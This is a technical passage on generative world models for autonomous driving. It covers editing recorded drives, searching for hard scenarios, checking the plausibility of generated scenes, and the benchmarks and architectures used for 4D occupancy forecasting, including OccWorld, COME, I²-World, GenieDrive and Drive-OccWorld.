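Developers can edit a real recording instead of inventing the traffic. Ren and colleagues further trained a general video model with seven billion parameters on about 20,000 hours of driving, then added control networks trained on 750 hours with detailed labels. To edit a drive, their program renders the recorded lane lines, traffic lights, signs and bounding boxes as an outline video. A language model rewrites the drive's caption for a new condition, such as night, snow or fog. The video model then fills in the outline to match the caption, and a second model extends the front view to the other cameras.

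One of the paper's own examples shows a weakness in the rewriting step. The original caption describes a suburban street at night, with palm trees and a few oncoming cars. The snowy version adds a dusting of snow to the fronds and describes the oncoming cars as "driving cautiously". But the outline video hasn't changed, so those cars move exactly as fast as they did in the recording. A lane detector can learn from this clip without harm, but a driving policy would learn to treat the path a human chose in the original weather as the correct path for a snowy road.

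Editing the ego vehicle's route is more ambitious. The result is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in a recorded episode if the ego vehicle had acted differently. Wayve's next model, GAIA-3, has a mode for testing what-if edge cases offline, according to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. It also offers "embodiment transfer", in which testers generate the same situation for a vehicle with a different arrangement of cameras. (It already has a successor: *BirdDreams* (2026), a paper from November, cites a GAIA-4 for closed-loop simulation.)

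Counterfactual scenarios depend on how other road users would have reacted, which is hard to know. Suppose the ego vehicle yielded at a narrow gap, and a developer wants to know whether it could safely have gone first. The answer depends on whether the oncoming driver would have slowed down. The recording doesn't show this, because that driver never needed to slow down. If the edited clip keeps the other car's motion unchanged, it may show a collision that a real driver would have avoided. If the model lets the other car react, the reaction is a guess based on how other drivers behaved elsewhere.

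### Borrowing from general video

Neither of these approaches helps much with generating an elephant if the generator was trained only on traffic video. The obvious remedy is to start with a model trained on a lot of other video, as Waymo did for the Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026. The model is based on Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model that was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos and generates interactive 3D environments. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar scans as well as camera images, matched to the sensors on its own cars.

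Engineers can control what Waymo's model generates in three ways. They can set the driving actions, for example to try a route the car didn't take. They can change the road layout, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users. They can also type a description, either to change just the weather or time of day or to generate a whole scene. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado, a vehicle with furniture on its roof, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. The model can also turn dashcam video into a simulation with lidar. A variant that uses less compute runs longer scenes, such as two drivers negotiating a narrow lane.

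Other groups use a similar training method. *HelloWorld* (2026) trains first on general video and footage from a vehicle fleet, with camera positions as the only control, then adds more structured driving labels in stages. It also trains the model to continue from its own output, since a simulator has to do that for as long as it runs.

General video teaches a world model how things look, but it is less clear how much physics it teaches. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 200 works on world models and concluded that current models sample likely visual patterns and do not solve physical equations. In the flooded cul-de-sac, for example, a model that has seen many floods can generate convincing ripples, but the right decision for a car depends on the depth of the water, which the model may not represent. Two runs of the same prompt could look alike but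 imply depths of 10 and 60 centimetres.

Generated lidar scans are also harder to check when the scenario is rare. Ren and colleagues also built a lidar generator that drops more laser returns when its caption mentions rain, as happens with wet surfaces. Researchers can compare this with real scans made in the rain. Real scans of elephants are much harder to find, so the generated ones are mostly extrapolated from trucks and pedestrians.

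Waymo published examples but no measurements, so it is hard to say how often a scene generated from a typed description is right. In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced a successor to the underlying technology in October. Its advertised improvements include better physics and more natural human motion.

### Looking for what a policy gets wrong

None of the methods so far takes the driving policy into account. They can all produce scenes that look dramatic and that the policy handles without trouble. To find hard scenes, a program can search for them directly:

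$$s^* = \arg\max_s\ \big[\, f_\pi(s) + \lambda \log p_{\text{road}}(s)\, \big]$$

The first term rewards scenes in which the policy fails, and the second penalises very unlikely scenes, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Without the second term, the search soon finds crashes that are not useful, such as one caused by a lorry driving straight at the ego vehicle. In practice nobody knows $p_{\text{road}}$, so developers replace it with limits on what other road users may do.

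*Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang et al., 2026) uses language models to control other road users. It adds one to eight characters to recorded scenes from nuPlan, a planning dataset, and gives them written instructions, such as to fetch an object from the road or direct traffic. Every two seconds, a language model selects each character's next action based on a description and a picture of the character's surroundings. For a human character, the model picks a direction and a speed, which a separate network turns into a smooth walking path. For a vehicle, it picks a manoeuvre such as a lane change, which the simulator's route planner carries out.

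This division of labour resembles DriveDreamer-2's script functions and has the same benefit. Vehicles collided and left the road more often when the language model controlled them directly. In ten types of scenario where a program could check the outcome, the characters followed their instructions 89% of the time, compared with 79% when the language model wrote out the path itself. Their movements are only partly realistic. Their acceleration is close to that of recorded pedestrians, but their average speed is 2.04 metres per second, about twice the 0.97 in the recordings.

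Gu and colleagues built more than 230 scenarios and ran eight planners on the part designed to provoke collisions. Safety scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, where 1 is best. Diffusion Planner had the highest score for progress along its route, 0.94, but scored 0.43 for safety. PDM Hybrid, which combines rules with learning, scored 0.86 for progress and 0.77 for safety. All eight planners faced the same scenes, so most of the difficulty in this benchmark depends on which planner is used.

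The benchmark has two main limitations. First, people wrote the scenarios, so it covers only failures that somebody thought of in advance and doesn't target the weak points of a particular planner. Second, in the collision track, the researchers generated the characters' paths once and replayed them for every planner, because running the characters live took about ten times as long (15.1 hours against 1.5, in a comparison with the simplest planner). A pedestrian in that track will therefore walk into the side of a car that has already stopped. Characters respond to the ego vehicle only in the separate track on understanding the situation, which tests decisions such as whether to honk or obey a police officer.

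These planners work from maps and object positions, not camera images. Adding a video generator would extend the search to end-to-end driving, but the search would then also exploit the generator's errors, as Ha and Schmidhuber's game-playing agent exploited errors in its world model. It would count both a smeared texture that confuses the object detector and a truly dangerous manoeuvre as failures.

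### Is the generated scene plausible?

A requested scenario, such as an elephant on the road, can be improbable but still plausible. FID and FVD are therefore of little help in checking plausibility, because they give better scores to scenes that resemble ordinary traffic. Plausibility checks test for specific things that can't happen or that contradict the request.

**Traffic rules** are the simplest check but the least decisive. A program can test whether cars stay on the road, stop at red lights and travel in the right direction. But one of Waymo's examples is a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, and a check that rejected it would discard the rare event the scene was meant to show. It makes more sense to apply the rules to every road user except the one meant to break them.

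**Physical feasibility** is a firmer test, because no driver can choose to exceed physical limits. A car moving at speed $v$ along a path of curvature $\kappa$ accelerates sideways at $v^2\kappa$, and ordinary tyres on a dry road allow roughly 10 m/s². GAIA-2 accepts speeds up to 75 m/s and curvatures up to 0.1 per metre. A speed and a curvature can each be reasonable alone but impossible together. At a moderate 20 m/s on the tightest curve, a car would need to accelerate sideways at 40 m/s², about four times what its tyres allow. Checking the requested path catches such combinations before any video is generated.

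Checking what the generator does with a feasible path is harder. *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories* (2026) recovers the camera's path from the generated video and measures how far it departs from the requested one. For the rest of the scene, it uses a vision-language model to check whether objects deform or pass through each other. Real recordings contain few violent manoeuvres, so some test clips come from the CARLA simulator, restyled by a neural network to look like nuScenes footage.

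**Agreement between views** matters because the policy combines all the cameras. *M4World* (2026) also relies on a vision-language model, using yes-or-no questions to check conditions such as whether the scene is sunny, then the objects in each view and whether neighbouring views show the same ones. Questions like these can catch a missing truck but are poorly suited to detecting a truck that is half a metre out of place.

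**Perception models** can measure an object's position, as the vehicle detector did in DriveDreamer4D. This works well for cars, which detectors are trained to recognize. But if a detector misses a generated elephant, the score doesn't show whether the elephant was badly drawn or was missing from the detector's training data. The check is therefore less reliable for unfamiliar scenes, where developers need it most.

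All these checks have to start from pixels because the models provide little else. Of the 163 systems that Wang, Deng and colleagues examined, only six let a user query the state of objects or physical parameters while the model runs. A program can look up the distance between a bumper and a pedestrian in a hand-built simulator, but in most world models that distance has to be estimated from the image.

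Developers often combine several checks into a filter that discards bad clips. Ren and colleagues used a vision-language model to check for faults such as vanishing objects and distorted shapes, and it discarded 3% of their clips. Its instructions allowed minor flaws, and there is no count of the serious flaws it missed, so the low rate could mean either that the generator was good or that the filter was lenient.

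ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports Wayve's figure for GAIA-3, a fivefold fall in the rejection rate of synthetic tests in early studies, but doesn't define "rejection" or give the rates. It probably means that reviewers or a filter judged a generated test unfit for use. If so, a fall from 50% to 10% would change what Wayve can do with the model, while a fall from 5% to 1% would mainly save some computing time. Neither would show that the remaining tests predict real driving.

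Public benchmarks at least state their definitions. DrivingGen measures how closely the whole set of videos resembles real driving, the quality of individual videos, consistency over time, and agreement with the requested trajectory. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) uses it to compare five driving models, including Vista and GEM. *VehDyn* (2026) focuses on vehicle dynamics. Both benchmarks suit driving better than FID alone. However, *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use.

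### Do synthetic rare scenes help on real ones?

Another check measures whether training on the generated clips improves performance on real rare scenes, regardless of how the clips look. In the most informative experiment of this type, Ren and colleagues trained a 3D lane-line detector on 2,000 real clips, then added generated versions of the same clips in other weather and light. They tested it on 2,800 separate real clips, including many in rain, in fog and at night. For comparison, they trained the same detector with Albumentations, a library that imitates rain, fog and darkness with simple image filters.

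The F1 scores below combine missed and false lanes into a number between 0 and 1. Both kinds of extra data match the real clips one for one.

| Training data | All test clips | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.532 | 0.458 | 0.524 | 0.547 |
| Real and filtered | 0.546 | 0.483 | 0.551 | 0.558 |
| Real and generated | 0.566 | 0.506 | 0.572 | 0.581 |

In rain, the generated clips raised the score by 0.048, or about 10%. The simple filters raised it by 0.025 with a tiny fraction of the compute. Given what Zeng and colleagues found about training length, it is fairer to compare the generated clips with the filters than with the real-only run, which probably involved fewer training steps than the mixed runs. The filtered and generated runs used the same proportions, so extra training is unlikely to explain the gap between them. The generated clips therefore appear to have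 a real benefit over the filters of roughly 0.02 in each column.

The benefit of adding synthetic data shrinks as real data becomes plentiful. In fog, the improvement over real data alone was 9.4% with 2,000 real clips but 2.4% with 20,000. More synthetic data isn't always better. In a test of vehicle detection with six cameras, adding one generated clip for every two real ones raised average precision from 0.333 to 0.345. Adding one for every real clip raised it only to 0.335, and in fog, precision fell slightly below the real-only result.

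A second experiment covered driving situations as well as weather. Ren and colleagues' 135,000 training clips contained too few sharp left turns and too few encounters with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. They found 1,000 more real clips of these situations, reserved 400 for testing and added the other 600 to the training data. From those 600 they generated about 3,000 variants in different weather. The baseline policy was trained on the added real clips but not on the variants.

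The variants made up at most 2% of the training set. With all of them included, the error in the predicted path over five seconds fell from 0.774 to 0.692 for vulnerable road users and from 1.269 to 1.186 for sharp left turns, while the error on ordinary driving was nearly unchanged (0.920 and 0.923). Longer training can't explain this, because 2% more data adds almost no training time. The errors also fell step by step as the researchers added more variants, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though 400 test clips is a small sample.

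In both experiments, "rare" means scarce in the training data. Rain and left turns are common on the road, and Ren and colleagues attribute the shortage of left turns to how they selected their clips. The variants repeated recorded movements, so no pedestrian stepped out earlier than in the original. The evaluation was also open-loop, and a smaller average distance from the human driver's path doesn't show that the car would have stopped in time.

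The same design would work for tight cut-ins, since large fleets must have recorded enough of them to fill a test set. It can't work for elephants on the road, because a developer with enough real recordings to measure the benefit would have much less need for generated ones.

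## What a 4D occupancy forecast is and how it is scored

A 4D occupancy forecast is a series of 3D grids that describe the space around the ego vehicle at several future moments, with time as the fourth dimension. The model divides this space into small cubes, called voxels, and labels each one as empty or as filled by a car, a pedestrian, road surface, vegetation or some other kind of thing. A full grid of these labels is the semantic occupancy of the scene at one moment. The distance between a bumper and a pedestrian is easy to read off such a grid, whereas in a generated video a program has to estimate it from pixels.

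In the description by Rahmani and colleagues, the model learns the probability of the coming grids, given the past grids and the planned actions:

$$p(O_{t+1},\dots,O_{t+n} \mid O_{\le t},\ a_t,\dots,a_{t+n-1})$$

Here $O$ is an occupancy grid and $n$ is the number of future steps. This is the general world-model formula with voxel grids as the scene states.

Most published forecasts use Occ3D-nuScenes, a set of occupancy labels for the nuScenes drives. Its grid extends 40 metres from the ego vehicle to the front, back and sides, and is 6.4 metres high. Each voxel is a 0.4-metre cube, so the grid has 200 × 200 × 16 voxels, or 640,000. Each voxel has one of 18 labels, including one for empty space. In the usual test, a model receives about two seconds of past grids and predicts the next three seconds in half-second steps.

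### What voxels capture and what they leave out

Feng and colleagues sort models that generate future scenes by whether they output images, bird's-eye views, occupancy or lidar point clouds. Older driving systems mostly put a 3D box around each road user and predict how the boxes will move.

Suppose a lorry is carrying a ladder that sticks out two metres behind the tailgate at windscreen height. A video shows the ladder but not how far away it is. A 3D box either stops at the tailgate and misses the ladder, or extends to the ladder's tip and includes the empty space underneath. A bird's-eye-view segmentation labels each patch of ground but has no height, so the ladder looks the same as a barrier on the road. A lidar forecast predicts where laser beams would hit the ladder, usually without classifying the object. An occupancy grid marks a row of five voxels behind the lorry as occupied and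 the voxels below them as empty.

The same applies to a fallen branch, the arm of a digger or a mattress that overhangs a car roof. Voxels can follow any outline, and a model can mark space as filled even when the object fits no familiar category. *OccWorld* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives this finer detail as one reason to predict occupancy. Another is that software can derive occupancy from accumulated lidar scans, whereas object boxes and HD maps are hard to annotate.

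Voxel size limits how much detail the grid can capture. A house brick fills about 2% of a 0.4-metre voxel, so the grid cannot accurately represent one lying in the lane.

Occupancy grids lack some information at any resolution. The label on a traffic light doesn't include its colour, and the voxels of a car don't show its indicators, its brake lights or what the driver intends to do. Rahmani and colleagues therefore see occupancy models as a complement to models of how individual road users behave, not a replacement. Semantic labels also don't separate objects of the same kind, so two cars parked bumper to bumper can form a single block of "car" voxels.

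A grid with one label per voxel also can't represent several possible futures. A network can calculate a probability for each voxel, but separate probabilities don't show which voxels would be occupied in the same future. A 50% chance of a pedestrian at the kerb and a 50% chance of one in the road might mean one person who could either wait or cross, or two uncertain detections. A planner would need to treat these cases differently.

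### True occupancy or cameras

Published forecasts start from one of two inputs. In the easier setting, the model receives the true occupancy of the past two seconds, taken from labels that researchers prepare after the drive. No car on the road has these labels. In the vision-centric setting, the model receives camera images, or occupancy that another network has estimated from them, so the system has to estimate the current occupancy before it can predict future occupancy.

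Scores from these settings can't be compared. I²-World, one of the better forecasters, scores 39.73 with true occupancy and 18.97 from cameras. Even two camera scores may not be comparable, because they also depend on the network that turns images into occupancy. DOME, another forecaster, scores 18.25 with one such network and 14.53 with another in published tables. All the Occ3D scores below come from the setting with true occupancy.

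### How the overlap score works

The basic measure is intersection over union (IoU), the number of voxels that the prediction and the truth share, divided by the number that either of them fills:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ counts the voxels that the model correctly marked as filled, $FP$ those it wrongly marked as filled, and $FN$ the filled voxels it missed. Researchers report this ratio in two forms, usually as percentages. Plain IoU treats everything that isn't empty as one class. Mean IoU (mIoU) averages the ratios calculated for each class, so bicycles, which fill few voxels, count as much as the road surface.

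A pedestrian might fill 20 voxels (2 × 2 × 5). If the model predicts the right shape but places it one voxel to the side, 10 voxels overlap and 30 are filled in the prediction, the ground truth or both. The score is 10/30, or 33%, for an error of 40 centimetres. A car of 12 × 5 × 4 voxels fills 240. Shifting it one voxel lengthwise gives 220/260, or 85%, and shifting it one voxel sideways gives 192/288, or 67%.

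The score therefore depends on the object's size in the direction of the error, not on how dangerous the error is. A pedestrian predicted 40 centimetres too close to the car's path gets the same 33% as one predicted 40 centimetres too far from it. Once the error reaches 80 centimetres, there is no overlap, and the total score is lower than if the pedestrian had been left out, because the wrongly filled voxels also count as errors.

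Very different forecasts can also get the same class score. A score of 33% for pedestrians could mean that every pedestrian was one voxel off, or that half were perfect and the other half were nowhere near the right place. A planner could probably cope with the first forecast by keeping a slightly larger distance, but not with the second.

A forecast that can't come true can even get a higher IoU than one that can. Suppose that, in many similar scenes, a pedestrian is equally likely to be waiting at the kerb or in the road two seconds later. A model that always picks one of the two places will be right half the time and have an IoU of 33% over all the scenes. A model that always predicts a pedestrian in both places will have an IoU of 50%, although the pedestrian is never in both.

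### Static background and the copied frame

*COME* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that static voxels make up more than 92.7% of the filled voxels in Occ3D-nuScenes. A forecaster that predicted the background perfectly but left out everything that moves would therefore have an IoU of about 93%. Averaging IoU over classes (mIoU) reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Only eight of the 17 filled classes are vehicles or people, so a forecaster with perfect scores on the other nine and zero on these eight would have an mIoU of 53%, higher than any published forecast discussed here.

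Given so much static background, one might expect to do well by assuming that nothing changes. Zheng, Chen and colleagues tested this with a baseline that copies the last true grid and presents it as the forecast for every future moment. Its mIoU was only 14.9 after one second and 8.5 after three, with an average of 11.33 over the forecasts for one, two and three seconds. (This average is the standard headline score.)

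The copied frame fails because the grid moves with the car. When the car drives at 10 metres per second, a building shifts 25 voxels through the grid in one second, so almost everything in the copy is in the wrong place. Bae and Kim's *Do Occupancy World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) corrects for this with a baseline that shifts and rotates the last true grid to match the path the car actually took. The baseline involves no learning and treats all other road users as stationary, yet its mIoU is 33.75, three times that of the plain copy. A large part of the forecasting score therefore comes from knowing where the ego vehicle will be rather than from predicting traffic.

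### OccWorld, step by step

OccWorld's design is based on language models. It turns each scene into a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and learns to predict the tokens of the next scene.

The first part, the tokeniser, compresses the grid. It gives each class a short list of learned numbers and stacks the voxels of each vertical column, which turns the 3D grid into a kind of image seen from above. A convolutional network then reduces this image from 200 × 200 cells to 50 × 50. Each cell now covers 1.6 by 1.6 metres over the full height of the grid, and a list of 128 numbers, $\hat z_{ij}$, describes its contents.

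Next, the tokeniser replaces each of these lists with the nearest entry in a codebook $\mathcal{C}$ of 512 learned entries:

$$z_{ij} = \arg\min_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \lVert \hat z_{ij} - c \rVert_2$$

The scene of 640,000 voxels is now 2,500 tokens, each with one of 512 possible values. A decoder learns to rebuild the original grid from these tokens. The tokeniser and decoder are trained together, without any forecasting, to make the rebuilt grid as close to the original as possible.

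Compression on this scale loses a lot of information. OccWorld's mIoU is only 66.4 even when it just reconstructs the present scene. A finer grid of 100 × 100 tokens raised that score to 78.1 but lowered the forecasting score from 17.1 to 12.4. Zheng, Chen and colleagues explain that such fine tokens capture too little of a scene's high-level content, which makes future tokens hard to predict.

The second part is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It adds one more token to the scene, for the ego vehicle's position. In each step, it does the following:

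- It lets the tokens within a scene exchange information, so that a token for the front of a bus can take account of the rear.
- It merges neighbouring tokens to get coarser versions of the scene, three scales in all.
- At each position and scale, it looks back over the earlier tokens in the same place and predicts the next one.
- It combines the scales into a prediction of the whole next scene, along with the ego vehicle's next displacement.

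OccWorld predicts all the tokens of the next scene at once, rather than one at a time as a language model does, because thousands of separate predictions per scene would be slow. The decoder turns these tokens back into voxels, and the transformer also takes them as input to predict the scene half a second later. Six of these steps produce a three-second forecast.

Although the ego token is small, removing it lowered mIoU from 17.1 to 15.1. When Zheng, Chen and colleagues kept the token but removed its access to its own history, mIoU fell further, to 12.1, because errors in predicting the car's own movement made the forecast of everything else less accurate.

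OccWorld averages 17.14 against 11.33 for the copied frame, but most of its lead comes from the first second. At three seconds, it scores 10.5 and the copy scores 8.5. OccWorld also fails to predict vehicles that enter the grid from outside. Some of its apparent errors may be faults in the labels, however. Zheng, Chen and colleagues show a case in which the predicted road surface looks more plausible than the labelled one, but the mismatch still lowers the model's score.

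### What later forecasters changed

DOME (2024) represents the compressed scene with continuous numbers instead of a codebook of 512 entries. A diffusion transformer generates the future grids, and a user can supply the path the ego vehicle should follow. DOME reconstructs the present scene with an mIoU of 83.1. Its forecasts score 27.10, ten points more than OccWorld's.

But DOME and OccWorld had different tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (2025) lists DOME's result as one obtained with the car's true future path, whereas OccWorld had to predict the path itself. Shi and colleagues tested their own model, COME, both ways, and it scored 34.23 with the true path and 21.29 with a predicted one. When they compared the second forecast with the true scene as viewed from the predicted position, the score rose to 34.00. COME had forecast the scene nearly as well as before,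 but from slightly the wrong position. A one-voxel error in the car's position can reduce the overlap for a wall one voxel thick from 100% to zero.

COME separates the car's movement from the movement of everything else. It converts all past grids to a fixed frame, in which buildings stand still. A simple network predicts the future in that frame, and COME then converts the prediction to the car's viewpoint at each future position. The converted prediction guides a diffusion model, similar to DOME, that fills in what the car hasn't seen yet.

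A model can get a higher overall score on this benchmark while predicting almost nothing in space that the past grids didn't cover. The simple network alone scored 39.12 overall, about five points more than the complete system, but its mIoU in that space was only 0.09, compared with 5.56 for the complete system. Shi and colleagues accept the lower overall score because a world model should be able to imagine unseen parts of the road, which seems right for a car that is driving into them.

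*I²-World* (Liao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) went back to a codebook but uses it in two stages. In the first, the tokeniser encodes the current scene roughly, then uses successively finer grids to encode what this version missed. In the second, it lines up earlier scenes with the current one and adds information from them. Together these changes raised the mIoU of the rebuilt scene from 66.5 to 81.2.

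It is less certain that the earlier scenes help by providing information about the past. *OccStress* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with blurred copies of the current scene, which contain no history, and the rebuilt grids scored slightly better (83.8 against 81.9). Part of the gain from adding earlier scenes probably comes from smoothing and extra capacity.

I²-World's forecasts depend heavily on the matrix that describes how the car moves and turns from one moment to the next. In the test, Liao and colleagues supplied the true matrix. A basic version without it scored 17.12, about the same as OccWorld. Adding the matrix doubled the score to 34.25, and all further refinements together added 5.5 points.

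*GenieDrive* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the highest score in this group. It compresses the scene into three flat maps of continuous numbers, one each for the top, front and side views. To recover the volume, the decoder multiplies the three maps' values at each point. This "tri-plane" code takes up 58% of the space of earlier codes and rebuilds the scene more accurately.

Earlier systems trained the compression model first, froze it, and then trained the forecaster. Yang, Liu and colleagues trained both parts of GenieDrive together on the forecasting task, which raised mIoU from 39.79 to 42.59. When DOME and I²-World were trained this way, their scores fell to 0.43 and 10.09. GenieDrive's continuous code seems to be part of the reason joint training worked, since a version with a codebook reached 39.09 at best.

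GenieDrive is also small and fast. It has 3.5 million parameters and runs at 41 frames per second, while COME has 693 million and needs about three seconds per frame, which is too slow for a moving car. GenieDrive's forecast can also guide a video generator. In one example, the resulting video showed a proper right turn, while the car stayed where it was in the video from Vista, a model that works only with video.

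The newest forecaster here is ReCast, which Bae and Kim published in November 2026. It uses the car's planned path to calculate where each point in a future grid would have been in each past grid, then uses the evidence around that location. This alignment raised the mIoU from 18.1 to 39.3, averaged over all six half-second steps. On the standard average, ReCast scores 37.44, lower than I²-World and GenieDrive. Bae and Kim designed it mainly to follow unusual paths correctly, which the standard test doesn't measure.

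All the models in this table received true past occupancy. The two rows without a model name are the baselines that learn nothing.

| Forecaster | Car's future path | mIoU, 1 s | mIoU, 2 s | mIoU, 3 s | Average mIoU | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last frame, copied | Ignored | 14.9 | 10.5 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 20.5 |
| OccWorld | Predicted | 25.8 | 15.1 | 10.5 | 17.1 | 26.6 |
| DOME | Supplied | 35.1 | 25.9 | 20.3 | 27.1 | 36.4 |
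| Last frame, moved along the true path | Supplied | 41.0 | 32.5 | 27.8 | 33.8 | 42.8 |
| COME | Supplied | 42.8 | 33.0 | 27.0 | 34.2 | 44.1 |
| ReCast | Supplied | 43.9 | 36.5 | 31.9 | 37.4 | 47.2 |
| I²-World | Supplied | 47.6 | 38.6 | 33.0 | 39.7 | 49.8 |
| GenieDrive | Supplied | 50.5 | 41.5 | 35.8 | 42.6 | 51.8 |

The published scores are reliable. Zheng, Hu and colleagues ran OccWorld, DOME, COME, I²-World and GenieDrive on the same 4,519 nuScenes samples, and every score was within 0.4 points of the published one.

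Progress has been smaller than the rise in mIoU from 17 to 43 suggests. DOME, with almost 400 million parameters, scores lower than a baseline that moves the last frame along the true path, and COME scores barely higher than that baseline. When the model has to predict the path, the best mIoU in Shi and colleagues' comparison is 22.71, from DFIT-OccWorld, which is less than six points above OccWorld.

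Bae and Kim also give separate results for the classes that can move, again averaged over six steps. The baseline, which moves the last frame along the path, scores 30.3 on these classes, compared with 32.2 for COME, 34.9 for ReCast and 35.5 for I²-World. The baseline probably does so well because many of the vehicles are parked or slow. Still, I²-World beats it by only about five points, even though how traffic moves is the part of the forecast that a planner can't get from geometry.

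The learned models have a clearer advantage in space that was outside all the past grids. At 10 metres per second, a three-second drive brings 30 metres of new road into the front of the grid. The shifted frame scores zero there, while ReCast scores 10.1 and I²-World scores 11.2. Low scores are expected, because a model can predict that the road and pavement continue, but the past grids don't show whether a van is parked there.

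### Cam4DOcc, flow and VPQ

Cam4DOcc is a 2024 benchmark for forecasting from cameras alone. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) describe it in detail in *Driving in the Occupancy World*, where they use it to test their vision-centric model, Drive-OccWorld. Cam4DOcc concentrates on objects that can move, which the Occ3D score neglects. It also converts these objects' positions at different times to the car's present frame of reference, so a forecaster gains much less from knowing where the car will go.

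The benchmark has two kinds of labels. For the inflated labels, software marks every voxel inside the 3D box around each vehicle or person as a "general movable object". This takes little work because nuScenes already has the boxes, but it loses the main advantage of occupancy, which is that it can represent an object's actual shape. The air above a car's bonnet counts as part of the car, and a ladder that sticks out of the box is left out. The fine-grained labels, from a dataset called nuScenes-Occupancy, follow the actual shapes. They are harder to predict, since a slight error lowers the score more for a thin shape than for a solid block. Scores on inflated labels therefore can't be compared with scores on fine-grained labels, or with the Occ3D scores above.

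To follow individual objects, forecasters also predict flow, an arrow for each filled voxel. Cam4DOcc uses backward centripetal flow, in which the arrow points from the voxel's current position to the centre of the same object one step earlier. If two cars are driving bumper to bumper, their voxels touch and have the same label, but the arrows lead to two different centres. A program can use this to separate the cars and give each the identity it had in the previous step.

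A measure called video panoptic quality (VPQ) scores the result. For each future moment, it matches predicted objects with real ones and calculates

$$\frac{\sum_{(p,q) \in TP} \mathrm{IoU}(p,q)}{|TP| + \tfrac{1}{2}|FP| + \tfrac{1}{2}|FN|}$$

Here $TP$ is the set of matched pairs of predicted and real objects, $FP$ is the set of predicted objects that don't exist, and $FN$ is the set of real objects that the model missed. A pair matches only if the two objects overlap enough and the predicted object has kept its identity over time.

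Suppose there are three real cars. The model predicts two of them, with overlaps of 0.8 and 0.6, misses the third and predicts a car that isn't there. The score is 1.4/3, or 47%. If the model has also confused the second car with a different one from an earlier moment, that match counts instead as one more missed car and one more false one. The score drops to 0.8/3, or 27%, although the predicted voxels and the IoU are unchanged. The difference can matter to a planner, which has to follow the same car over time to tell whether it has been braking or pulling out.

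## How Drive-OccWorld forecasts occupancy and chooses a trajectory

Drive-OccWorld forecasts occupancy and flow from camera images, then uses the forecast to choose the ego vehicle's path. Yang and colleagues, at Zhejiang University and Huawei, released it in August 2024. In each half-second step, a network forecasts the next occupancy grid, and a planner scores several possible moves against that grid and chooses one. The network then takes the chosen move as the action for its next forecast.

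In an invented example, the ego vehicle is driving at 8 metres per second down a narrow street. A parked van juts into its lane from the right, and a cyclist is coming the other way.

### From camera images to a grid

The first part, the history encoder, takes the current images from all the cameras, along with those from half a second and one second earlier. It follows the design of BEVFormer, a widely used network for turning camera images into a bird's-eye view. An image network extracts features from each image, and a six-layer transformer then arranges them in a 200 × 200 grid that extends 51.2 metres from the car in each direction. To fill a cell, the transformer calculates where the space above that patch of ground would appear in each camera image and collects the features from there.

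The main weakness is depth, because every point along a line of sight falls on the same pixel. The cells behind the van therefore receive much the same features as the cells that contain it. Yang and colleagues plotted the grid and found streaks along these lines of sight.

### Rescaling the features

The second part, the memory queue, stores the grids for the present and the recent past. Before the decoder uses them, the network rescales the features $F$ in each cell:

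$$\tilde F = \gamma \cdot \mathrm{LayerNorm}(F) + \beta$$

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a cell's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, which puts all cells on the same scale. In most networks, the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ are fixed after training. Drive-OccWorld calculates them afresh for each scene, from three kinds of information:

- **Semantics.** A small network predicts what fills each voxel, and a convolution turns the most likely labels into $\gamma$ and $\beta$. This can strengthen the cells that contain the van and weaken the streak behind it.
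- **Ego motion.** Another small network calculates $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from the matrix that describes how the ego vehicle moves and turns between a past moment and a future one.
- **The motion of others.** The network predicts the backward flow of each voxel and derives $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from it, so the cyclist's cells get a different adjustment from the van's.

Rescaling can mark the cyclist's cells as moving, but it doesn't move anything from one cell to another, so the decoder still has to predict where the cyclist will be. The semantic step also depends on the small network's predicted labels. If the network labels the cyclist as empty space, the rescaling could weaken the features that showed a cyclist was there.

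### Forecasting under an action

The world decoder is a transformer with three layers. It starts from a grid of learned queries, one for each cell of the future scene, and fills them in. In each layer:

1. The cells exchange information with one another.
2. Each cell gathers features from the stored grids. The ego vehicle has moved in the meantime, so the program uses its motion to calculate where in each past grid to look.
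3. The cells take in the action through cross-attention, which lets each cell draw on the encoded action to a different degree.
4. A small network processes each cell's result.

The first two operations sample only a few locations for each cell, because comparing all 40,000 cells with one another would take too much memory.

A user can specify the action as a velocity in metres per second, a steering angle (which the program converts to the curvature of the path), a displacement to the next position, or a command to go forward, turn left or turn right. The program encodes the inputs as sines and cosines at several frequencies, which makes small differences in speed or curvature easier for the network to distinguish. It then combines them into one embedding, so the same decoder can work with any mixture of the four.

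Finally, a prediction head turns each cell into a column of 16 voxels, each with a label and a flow arrow. These voxels are about half a metre on each side, compared with 0.2 metres in the labels, so the outlines of thin objects will be rough. The predicted features join the memory, and the decoder repeats the process for the next half-second. Four steps give the standard two-second forecast.

Drive-OccWorld is slow. With three sets of images and the longest memory, it takes about 650 milliseconds on an A6000 graphics card (401 for the encoder, 26 for the memory and 220 for the decoder), so the moment that the first step describes has already passed when the forecast is ready. A car could save time by keeping the features of earlier images, since encoding one new set takes only about 140 milliseconds. Yang and colleagues also tried a version that uses only the current images, which takes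 340 milliseconds but lowers future mIoU from 14.1 to 12.1.

### Scoring the candidates

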